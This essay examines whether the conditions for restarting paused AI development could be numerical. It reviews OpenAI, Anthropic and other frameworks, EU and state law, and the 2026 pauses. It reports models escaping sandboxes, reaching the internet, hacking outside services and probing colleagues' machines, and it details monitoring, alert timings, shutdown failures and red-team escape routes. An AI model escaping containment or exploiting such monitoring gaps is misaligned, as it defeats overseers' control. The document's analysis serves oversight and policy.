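# Can the standard for restarting paused AI development be a number?

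## What is a resumption standard, and what would make it numerical?

A resumption standard is what someone must show before AI work paused for safety reasons may restart. OpenAI needed one in September 2026, after it halted training of its most capable models because one of them had gotten limited internet access from an environment that should have had none. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). Training restarted on 1 October, eleven days into the pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

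"Confident" describes a state of mind, which an outsider cannot check, and two careful engineers with the same test results may disagree about whether they are confident. A company could replace it with something firmer, such as a list of repairs, the signatures of certain officers, or a figure like the share of escape attempts that its alarms catch. A figure is appealing because anyone with the test records can see whether the company has reached it. The question will recur, since OpenAI said in the same statement that it expects to have to "hit pause" again.

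### What a developer can pause

A pause is a deliberate stop to AI work, usually only some of it, for safety reasons. A large language model is trained in several stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. In reinforcement learning, it then attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In many of these tasks the model now works as an "agent", running code and using software tools over many steps, so it can do damage before any customer uses it. If the grader rewards a shortcut that nobody wanted, the model learns the shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking. This is one source of misalignment, in which a model acts in ways or pursues goals that its developers did not intend.

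A developer can stop one training run or all reinforcement learning, bar its own staff from using a model, suspend an evaluation (a test of what the model can do or tends to do), or hold back a release. OpenAI did all of these in 2026. In July it withdrew internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its existing tests had not captured, and later restored limited access, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In August it put its largest planned reinforcement-learning runs on hold but continued smaller training runs and evaluations, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI wanted the smaller runs to supply evidence about the model's behaviour and OpenAI's safeguards before the big run went ahead, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run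 on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A company that stops everything also stops learning about the model, so a total pause is harder to end on the basis of evidence than a partial one.

What a developer must show depends on whether it wants to restart training, internal use or release. A model in training runs in a closed environment, and its developers do not yet know how well-behaved it is, so the case for continuing rests mostly on containment and monitoring. Once employees use the model for real work, it has access to company code and the internet. The developer has deliberately removed most of the containment, so the case depends much more on the model's own dispositions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes this shift across research, internal use and release, with a safety review before each step to the next. Release also adds outsiders who may want to misuse the model.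 A company can therefore learn very little about whether it can release a model from proof that the training environment is sealed, and a resumption standard has to specify which activity it covers.

### Safeguards and safety cases

A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk. Alignment training shapes what the model tends to do. Containment sets technical limits on what the model can reach or change, usually by running it in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Monitoring looks for signs of trouble as the model works. In the system OpenAI described in August, classifiers inspect the model's activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which review the model's actions and any available reasoning. Help Net Security reports that this takes roughly 20 per cent more computing. Shutdown stops the work after an alarm. Residual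 risk is the risk that remains with all of these safeguards in place.

Developers test safeguards by red-teaming, which means having people or models try to defeat them. The results are open to doubt because a model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would elsewhere.

A safety case is the document that connects safeguards to a decision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives nearly the same definition and adds that the argument must be defensible. Safety cases spread through energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s shook the belief that following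 design rules was enough. Each one has an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope that sets out the conditions in which they hold. The developer has to argue about outcomes, not just report that it used the best available tests.

OpenAI's safety case for the run that went wrong in September assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Zinner (2026) judges in *What Would It Take to Restart?* that the first assumption failed outright and the second "half-held". OpenAI describes full safety cases for training as an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case does not require a number, though an objective can contain one.

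### Three ways to decide

Suppose a developer is some weeks into a reinforcement-learning run when the model escapes its sandbox and posts a file on a public website. The monitor raises an alert, but the automatic shutdown fails, and an engineer stops the run by hand forty minutes later. The developer pauses the run. Two weeks later, engineers have closed the hole and repaired the shutdown. A red team has attacked the containment every day and found five more holes, the latest yesterday, all now closed. The red team has also staged 500 escape attempts to test the monitor, which flagged 499. A rival will release a new model next month. May the developer restart the run?

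Under ad hoc judgement, the people in charge decide case by case whether to restart, with no criteria published beforehand. For example, the chief executive calls a meeting, the engineers report that every known flaw is fixed, and the run restarts on Monday. This may well be the right decision, because the people at the meeting could weigh everything they knew, including facts that no rule-writer would have foreseen. But they were all thinking about a rival's release date, and nobody can say what evidence would have led them to keep the run paused.

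Under structured judgement, named people decide by applying criteria written beforehand, not all of which are numerical. Suppose the developer had written in the spring that a run restarts only when engineers have found and repaired the cause, the shutdown has worked in a drill, and the red team has stopped finding new ways out, and that three officers must all agree. The head of safety refuses because of the hole found yesterday, so the run stays paused. She may be too cautious, and a colleague might read "stopped finding" more generously, but they are arguing over a written criterion, and the refusal is recorded under her name. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI has proposed a similar arrangement for its own training runs, in which several senior managers review the safety case and each holds a veto.

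A numerical threshold is a value, fixed in advance, for a measured or estimated quantity, and it settles whether the developer has met the standard. Suppose the spring document had instead required the monitor to flag at least 99 per cent of staged escape attempts, with 95 per cent confidence. If the monitor flagged 499 out of 500, it would pass and the run would restart that afternoon. If it flagged only 490, the run would stay paused. Neither impatience nor the executives' feelings about their rival would affect the decision, and an outsider could check the result. Yesterday's hole would not affect the decision either, because the rule covers only the share of staged attempts that the monitor flags.

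The line between numerical standards and other kinds is not sharp, because written criteria can include figures and someone has to use judgement to choose a threshold of 99 per cent over 95. A standard is fully numerical if no one has anything left to decide once the result has been measured.

### Capability, risk and safeguard thresholds

The number in a resumption standard could measure the model, the danger it poses or the protections against that danger. People who call for "a threshold" often don't say which they mean.

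A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which extra safeguards, or a stop, become necessary. It need not be a number. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's comparison of twelve company policies, reports that Microsoft describes its levels in words and defends this as more flexible, while xAI writes of quantitative thresholds. OpenAI's two levels, "High" and "Critical", are also defined in words. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for a model at the Critical level during development as well as at release, so that level is relevant to pauses in training.

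OpenAI has since moved towards a measured quantity. Its leaders proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human ability, and companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company favours basing these limits on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, with lower values meaning better prediction. A value of 10 means, roughly, that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it had ten equally likely candidates.

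A capability threshold is of limited use for deciding when to resume development. It can show that a model needs stronger safeguards but not whether they are in place, because two weeks spent repairing safeguards would leave the model's capabilities unchanged.

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a harm of stated severity over a stated period. In a sample safety case offered purely as an illustration, Buhl and colleagues treat a system's risk as unacceptable if its probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more per year. This kind of threshold comes closest to what the public cares about, but it is also the furthest from anything a laboratory can observe. Measuring such a low probability directly would require running a model for millions of years.

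A safeguard threshold is a minimum measured performance of a protective measure, like the 99 per cent in the invented case. In a real example, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing and can halt research workloads within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company has presented these figures as a target and a description of its systems, not as conditions for restarting. Safeguard figures are comparatively easy to measure, but on their own they are little help in judging danger. A monitor that flags 99 per cent of escape attempts misses ten in every thousand, and whether that is tolerable depends on what the model can do in those ten.

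### The parts of a complete numerical standard

A complete standard needs a quantity, a limit, a confidence level, a test procedure and a period of validity, so "ninety-nine per cent detection" is not yet a standard. A developer that leaves out any of these elements can still decide that element later.

The quantity must be defined exactly. In the invented case, it might be the share of staged escape attempts that the monitor flags within ten minutes, since an alert the next morning is of little use. The limit in that case is 99 per cent.

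The confidence level limits the chance that a monitor passes by luck. Suppose the monitor had flagged 497 of 500 attempts, or 99.4 per cent. A monitor whose true rate is only 99 per cent would do at least that well in about a quarter of such tests. With 499 flagged, the chance drops to about 4 per cent, and only then can the developer claim 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is above the 99 per cent limit. Without a stated confidence level, both results would pass.

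The test procedure specifies who writes the escape attempts, which model carries them out, and whether the monitor's builders may see them beforehand. A team that writes easy attempts will get a high score. The procedure also determines whether anyone else can repeat the measurement. InfoCom notes that OpenAI's perplexity values come from the company's internal code and that third parties cannot verify them. For outsiders, that proposal therefore still lacks a test procedure.

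The period of validity is needed because models change. An expiry condition is a date, or a change in capability, after which permission to continue lapses and the developer must obtain it again. The sample case from Buhl and colleagues includes two buffers. One covers a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools), and the other covers further training, up to 10 per cent of the original pre-training computation. If the model exceeds either buffer, the developer must prepare a new safety case. A buffer works only if the safeguards have a safety margin, the factor by which they exceed what the present model requires.

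### Why a restart needs more than a stop

There are good reasons to set separate thresholds for stopping and resuming work, rather than using a single line where work stops when a figure falls below it and resumes when the figure climbs back.

Under OpenAI's alert procedure, unresolved doubt about an alert is enough to stop work. Help Net Security reports that when monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the company expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It would be reckless to reverse the rule and resume work unless someone could prove within 30 minutes that it was dangerous. A mistaken restart can cause irreversible harm, while a mistaken stop wastes time and computing power.

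The evidence also differs. Before an incident, a developer may have had fair grounds for believing that its containment worked. Afterwards it knows that at least one of those grounds was false, and it has to rebuild the argument. Buhl and colleagues write that all safety cases start from the presumption that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise, which suits a restart well. A lack of alarms during the pause is not evidence of safety, because the model is not running. The developer needs positive evidence, such as a repaired shutdown that has worked in a drill or a red team that has tried hard to defeat the safeguards and failed. A company might therefore stop work when its detection rate falls below 95 per cent and restart only when it reaches 99, similar to the gap between a thermostat's on and off temperatures that keeps the heating from switching constantly.

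However, the gap should not be so wide that restarting becomes too hard, because people will then hesitate to stop. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and safety research was among the work that had to move to secured environments before it could continue. An engineer who knows that lifting a pause takes weeks has a reason to persuade himself, as the half hour runs out, that the alert was false.

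## Do existing policies and laws say when paused AI work may restart?

Most company policies and statutes do not say when paused AI work may restart. They set out in some detail when a developer must test a model, report on it or stop work on it, but they either give no rule for ending the stop or let the developer judge whether its safeguards are good enough. In December 2025, METR compared twelve company policies and identified nine common elements. These include conditions for halting release and conditions for halting development, but none of the nine covers restarting.

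### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical work, cyberattacks, and AI research that speeds up AI development. When a model reaches the Critical level in any of them, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this rule lets development restart once OpenAI has specified the safeguards and controls, which could be long before anyone has built or tested them.

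The requirement for safeguards during development closes part of this gap. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, can recommend going ahead if it is "confident" that they do. Senior management makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. This is structured judgement because the framework specifies who decides and gives them a criterion, but that criterion is confidence, which is also what OpenAI cited in September.

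The framework leaves room for numbers. For each safeguard, OpenAI commits to choosing a measure of how well it works and an "efficacy threshold" it must reach. The framework gives no general values for these thresholds, and OpenAI describes its sample assessments as illustrations, not a checklist. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the safeguard sections specify no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". This criticism is fair for restarts, because an outsider cannot tell from the document whether, for example, a sandbox that a red team breaks out of once a month is good enough.

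OpenAI had to apply the clause in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused only the activities that fell short of its new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes many Astra workloads as paused until engineers have moved them to environments that meet "the new security bar". The bar consists of engineering requirements and includes no score. The requirements include stronger isolation and network controls that still hold if an attacker compromises any single component.

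That is narrower than "halt further development". OpenAI could reply that its assessment of Astra was only preliminary, or that it had specified the safeguards by writing the new requirements and so had met the condition for continuing. The condition is weak because a company with its documents ready can meet it on the day the halt begins.

If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may also lower its own safeguard requirements in that area. It must first judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had earlier said it would not release any model above "medium" risk.

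The clause makes some sense for misuse, because withholding a dangerous capability from criminals achieves less if they can already get it elsewhere. The argument is much weaker for a model that may escape during training, because a competitor's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's sandbox more secure. But the clause covers the safeguards for a whole area of capability, so a paused run could in principle become eligible to restart even though neither the model nor its containment had changed.

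In the April 2025 text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It announced the revision on 18 August 2026, eleven days after deciding that Astra might have reached that level. Most of the existing framework dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI appears not to have published a replacement by the end of November. In September, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before "continuing" any frontier reinforcement-learning run, and that it was working on a framework to codify this. "Continuing" would naturally include restarting, so the new framework could contain the restart rule that the old one lacks.

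### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published a second document in May 2026 to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The second document applies parts of that framework to specific legal duties.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to a resumption standard. The company may approve a model for "continued development and internal use" if the residual risk is within acceptable levels after allowing for safety margins. Staff must record why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI must also update its risk report if it has reason to think that something, such as further training or a serious incident, has undermined the basis for accepting the risk.

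However, the framework does not define an acceptable level of risk in figures, and staff use "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a higher tier of risk. The framework describes its cyber tiers as "measurable thresholds", but the top tier depends on whether a model can break into "many" well-defended systems, and the number is not specified. The size of the safety margin is not specified either, though OpenAI gives the example that it has, as a precaution, treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out.

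OpenAI's risk procedures also may not cover a training run that the company has stopped halfway. They apply to models it has released and, in some cases, to models in internal use that might get around oversight.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the rest

Anthropic's policy once had the clearest pause commitment in the industry. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause training whenever its ability to build larger models outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures for them. The second version included a restart condition. If a model in training proved as capable as one that needed a higher security standard, Anthropic would pause the run until it had put that standard in place and established that it was sufficient for the model. The condition contained no number, but it required safeguards to be in place and checked,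 which is stricter than OpenAI's requirement that they be "specified".

Under version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic no longer pledges to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, even when its safeguards are inadequate. A pause that depends on having a lead could end because a competitor has caught up, and the company would then resume work on a model that was as dangerous as before.

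Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.0, the one in METR's comparison, defines these levels in words. For example, the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers models that help people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm "at severe scale". Once a model has reached a level, Google DeepMind releases it only after a corporate governance body has found the safety case adequate. The framework leaves adequacy to that body's judgement.

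METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies. Under Meta's policy, which is typical, the company will stop development if it cannot mitigate the risk from a model that has reached the critical threshold. Presumably Meta could restart once it had found a way to mitigate that risk.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the main exception to the preference for words. Its policy of August 2025 makes release conditional on a model answering fewer than one in 20 of the restricted queries put to it, such as requests for help with weapons. This is a true numerical threshold, and it gives permission to go ahead. It applies to release, though, and a model that refuses dangerous questions from users may still break out of its sandbox during training.

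### Public commitments and laws

Governments have mostly built on the policies that companies write for themselves. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and four more have joined since. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This implies that a company could resume work once its safeguards had brought the risk back below the threshold. Each company sets its own thresholds, which could have been probabilities, but most chose capability thresholds instead.

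The fullest public rule is in the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory must define tiers of risk for each serious danger, and METR quotes the requirement that these tiers be "measurable". At least one tier must be above any the model has reached. The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for improvements in the model after testing, weaknesses in the tests, and safeguards that someone might defeat. It may continue development only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it must first take measures to make the risk acceptable, such as adding safeguards and assessing the risk again.

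A developer that followed this after an incident would have a procedure for restarting. However, the Code does not set the size of the margin or the acceptable level of risk, and the developer judges its own case.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Before doing so, it can open a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers to put safeguards in place, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds to act. Commitments negotiated for that one case would then settle the matter. The power to restrict covers the sale and supply of a model in Europe, so it is poorly suited to a training run that has gone wrong in a laboratory elsewhere.

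California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but it does not order anyone to stop. The text that METR quotes also obliges a developer to "implement" and "comply with" its own framework. A company would therefore be legally bound by a precise restart condition in its published framework, but a promise only to be confident before restarting would bind it to very little. The state can still go to court, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI over the July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other incidents that the attorney general said showed a "loss of control".

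New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, encourages states to converge on the safeguards that these two laws share with Illinois's SB 315. He also calls for shared standards on when development should "slow or stop", but does not mention standards for resuming it.

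### Proposals for wider halts

Advocates of a general halt have had to consider when it would end, because critics ask how long it would last. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. During that time, laboratories and independent experts were to agree on safety protocols that would make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The actual test for restarting was that standard of proof, which comes from criminal law, where juries apply it without a percentage.

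The same organisation's statement of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that people could develop it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Polls could measure both conditions, but the statement gives no percentage and does not define whose consensus counts. No company policy has an equivalent of the public-support condition. No safety test could satisfy that condition, because it makes the restart a political choice as well as a technical one.

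The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. It would prohibit training runs above a fixed amount of computation until AI development could proceed without the risk of catastrophe. Inspectors could verify compliance with the numerical limit, but somebody would have to judge when the condition for lifting it had been met. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would prohibit superintelligence for 20 years.

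*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation that would slow development without a general halt. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). One proposal would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Another would let regulators block the training or release of models beyond certain capability thresholds unless they had equivalent safeguards, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The block would presumably end once a model had those safeguards, but someone would have to decide what counts as equivalent.

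On the same day, 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on superhuman capability. The company favours perplexity as a measure for these limits but has not yet set a value for them. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, so it needs no condition for lifting the ban.

### What the existing numbers do

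These rules and proposals contain plenty of numbers. The compute limits count the arithmetical operations that a developer uses to train a model.

| Number | Where it appears | What happens at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Preparedness Framework | The harm is severe enough for the framework to cover it |
| More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | Frontier Governance Framework | The risk counts as systemic |
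| A generation of AI progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Preparedness Framework | The model is at the Critical level and development must halt |
| Two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year | Anthropic's policy | The model crosses a threshold for automated AI research |
| 10²⁵ operations | EU AI Act | The law presumes systemic risk and extra duties begin |
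| 10²⁶ operations | California's SB 53 | The model counts as a frontier model |
| 10²⁴ operations | Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft | Training is illegal |
| Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries answered | xAI's policy | The company may release the model |
| 14 days | Anthropic's own waiting period | Staff may use a new model for research on its successor |
| 60 to 90 days | Amodei's proposal | The same, as a legal rule |
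| 6 months | 2023 open letter | The pause may end, at the earliest |
| 20 years | *A Narrow Path* | The planned prohibition has run its course |

The first seven define a danger, trigger a duty or forbid something, but none of them could end a pause. The number of operations used to train a model, such as 10²⁶, stays the same however much its developer improves the sandbox. The damage figures could not end a pause either, because they describe only how bad an event would be, and none of these texts gives an acceptable probability for 50 deaths or for thousands.

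The figures for research speed at least measure what a model can do, but developers set different thresholds. A model that made AI progress three times as fast would pass Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's, which is five times, although OpenAI also has a second test, a research agent with superhuman ability.

Four of the five numbers that do allow work to proceed are waiting periods. A waiting period gives people time to find problems, and anyone can verify that it has passed. But it ends on schedule whether people looked and found nothing, found a flaw and repaired it, or never looked. In the invented case, where a new hole was discovered yesterday, the developer could wait out Anthropic's 14 days without becoming any safer.

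The only remaining number is xAI's refusal rate, which governs release. For a paused training run, the closest thing to a numerical standard for restarting is the set of efficacy thresholds that OpenAI has committed to choosing for its safeguards. These would become such a standard if OpenAI published them in advance and required its safeguards to meet them before work resumed. Until then, nobody outside the company can tell whether the thresholds are demanding or whether staff choose them after seeing the test results.

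## How were the AI pauses of 2026 ended?

OpenAI used judgement to decide when to end its 2026 pauses, and Anthropic appears to have done the same, except for one delay whose length it set in advance. Neither company seems to have announced a measured value that its safeguards had to reach before work could resume. OpenAI published figures, but they describe how quickly it responds to an alarm and how much its monitoring costs. Work had usually resumed by the time OpenAI explained why.

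### Internal use of a long-horizon model

The earliest of these pauses ended several weeks before OpenAI disclosed it on 20 July. The company had stopped its staff from using a model built for long tasks, then restored limited access. It did not say when the pause started or ended.

Unlike earlier models, which gave up when they encountered a restriction, this one often kept trying. Researchers once told it to post its results only on an internal channel. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published the results on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other people working on the same benchmark had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

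During the pause, OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures it had seen and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of checking one action at a time, and that can halt the session and prompt the user to review it. To test the monitoring, engineers replayed "a small set" of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards switched on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. It concluded that limited access could resume.

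The replay usefully tested the same model in the settings where it had gone wrong. It is weaker evidence about new situations, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards with the old failures in view. The company also gave no count of the situations, the misaligned actions or the misses, and the number of situations matters. If there had been 20 situations with no serious misses, for example, OpenAI could have ruled out only a serious-miss rate above about 14 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. OpenAI adds that a replay does not always reproduce the original misbehaviour, so some of the situations may not have tested the monitor at all.

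Whether there were "no serious misses" also depends on how someone rates severity. In one of the misses that OpenAI rated as minor, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. An assessor who rated these actions by what the model attempted might call them serious.

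OpenAI reports that it saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the weeks after access resumed. This is useful evidence, and in one way better than the replay because it comes from real work, but OpenAI could collect it only by restarting first. It reduced the risk by restoring access to a limited group and watching what happened. It has since tuned the safeguards to interrupt users less often, which it says did not weaken them, so staff now work under a somewhat different system from the one in the replay.

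### The pauses after the Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, Fortune reports. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI's August post, it restored a more restricted way of running code "fairly quickly", then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others waited for further changes.

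Restarting piece by piece lets a developer begin with the work that is easiest to secure. It also replaces one visible decision with many small ones that outsiders can hardly follow. On 18 August, OpenAI said that "a significant number" of workloads were still paused, without saying how many there were or how many had restarted.

By then the company had a second reason for caution. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) had reported on 7 August that OpenAI's Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI noted that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach.

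The August post also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI wrote about this pause in the past tense, so the public apparently learned of it only after it had ended. During the pause, the company hardened and red-teamed its research environments and extended its monitoring to more of its work. It did not publish the red team's findings or say what result would have extended the pause.

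OpenAI requires its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. For Astra, the requirement covers every use with tools. The post sets two half-hour limits, one for issuing an alert and one for staff to show that the alert is false. Even if everyone met both limits, a model could run for about an hour after the first sign of trouble.

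This monitoring requires roughly 20 per cent more computing, though the amount varies considerably between workloads. That is a lot for a company short of computing power, and it suggests that OpenAI takes monitoring seriously. The post gives no detection rate, and one cannot be inferred from the computing figure, because a monitor that uses 20 per cent more computing could catch nearly every escape attempt or miss half of them.

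OpenAI was more open about its largest planned reinforcement-learning run. It said the run would stay on hold while smaller runs and tests supplied evidence about the model's behaviour, its alignment and the safeguards. This is the closest the company came in August to publishing criteria in advance. It said what kinds of evidence it wanted, but not how much would be enough or when it expected to have it. An outsider who later saw the run go ahead could not tell from this statement whether the evidence was overwhelming or barely adequate.

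On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Some of the paused work had restarted during August, even as OpenAI's assessment of the model became more worrying. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen and test its protections, so those protections could justify resuming work, rather than any change in the model's abilities. OpenAI therefore could not have used the Critical threshold, the only formal threshold involved, to decide when to resume.

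Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked the August restarts. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research each had a researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, but they assessed its monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI was expanding the system while they worked.

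### The escape of 20 September

The next incident tested the strengthened safeguards. On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring detected this in less than 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it soon afterwards. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and someone cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later. These timings come from OpenAI's report of 25 September, as summarised in Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) gives the same timings. NDTV's syndicated story *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which cannot be right if an 11-day pause ended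 on 1 October.

OpenAI's safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that got through. The escape disproved the first assumption. The second held on the narrowest reading, since the alert came in half the time OpenAI allows. But Zinner's verdict that it only "half-held" seems fair, because the point of detecting an escape is to stop it. OpenAI's rule gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity, and the run continued for about five times that long.

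The events of 20 September would have met a standard for running this model based on detection rate, or on an alert within 30 minutes, but would clearly have failed one based on the time from escape to shutdown. Both kinds of standard measure something reasonable. Before the incident, a developer might well have chosen detection rate or alert time, because a monitor is easier to test alone than in combination with an automatic shutdown and a tired engineer.

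OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It repaired the sandbox by adding blocks in two independent layers, so that a single mistake should no longer let a model out. It also decided not to resume training the model that had escaped, so any replacement has to come from a new training run. Repairing a sandbox does not show what a model learned from escaping it, but because OpenAI abandoned the model, it no longer had to show that the model was fit to continue.

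### The restart of 1 October

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. It published its main explanation for resuming three weeks later, on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

Most of the evidence came from red-teaming. OpenAI had teams of agents, powered by its best models for cyber work, attack isolated copies of its own infrastructure. According to Diario TI, it gave the agents code and configuration details, which made the test harder to pass than one in which attackers start with nothing. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI uses and mistakes in services that it runs. They used these to escape from sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate with agents they should have been isolated from. Engineers patched software and tightened network restrictions,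 and OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers of the affected programs.

According to the company's summary of the result, quoted in The Tribune, its agents had found no way onto the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding what they were doing. This finding is qualitative and narrow. The agents did get out, and the finding rules out only routes that were both trivial to use and hidden from the monitors. A hidden route that took skill or persistence could still exist, as could an easy one that would set off an alarm.

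OpenAI could defend tolerating both, because it relies on several layers of protection and had repaired many of the flaws its agents found. An escape that triggers an alarm does little harm if someone stops it quickly. But the alarm had gone off on 20 September too, and the model had run for another two and a half hours. The finding is reassuring only if the shutdown now works. OpenAI says it improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before restarting, but the published accounts include no results from a drill.

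"Trivially" has no published definition either. It might mean that an agent needs less than an hour, or that more than one attempt in a hundred succeeds, or it might only reflect the engineers' impression of how easy the task was. In a shorter statement on the same day, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said that the agents had found no route they could "easily" exploit while hidden. That is a stronger claim, because a route can be easy to exploit without being trivial. If OpenAI had set a threshold in advance, the two statements would presumably have agreed.

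OpenAI could have set a numerical standard in September, such as restarting training once its agents had attacked the environment for a stated number of hours without an escape lasting more than ten minutes. It must have records of how long the agents ran and how often they succeeded, but it has published neither. Readers therefore can't tell whether the agents searched for a few days or the equivalent of years without finding an easy hidden route.

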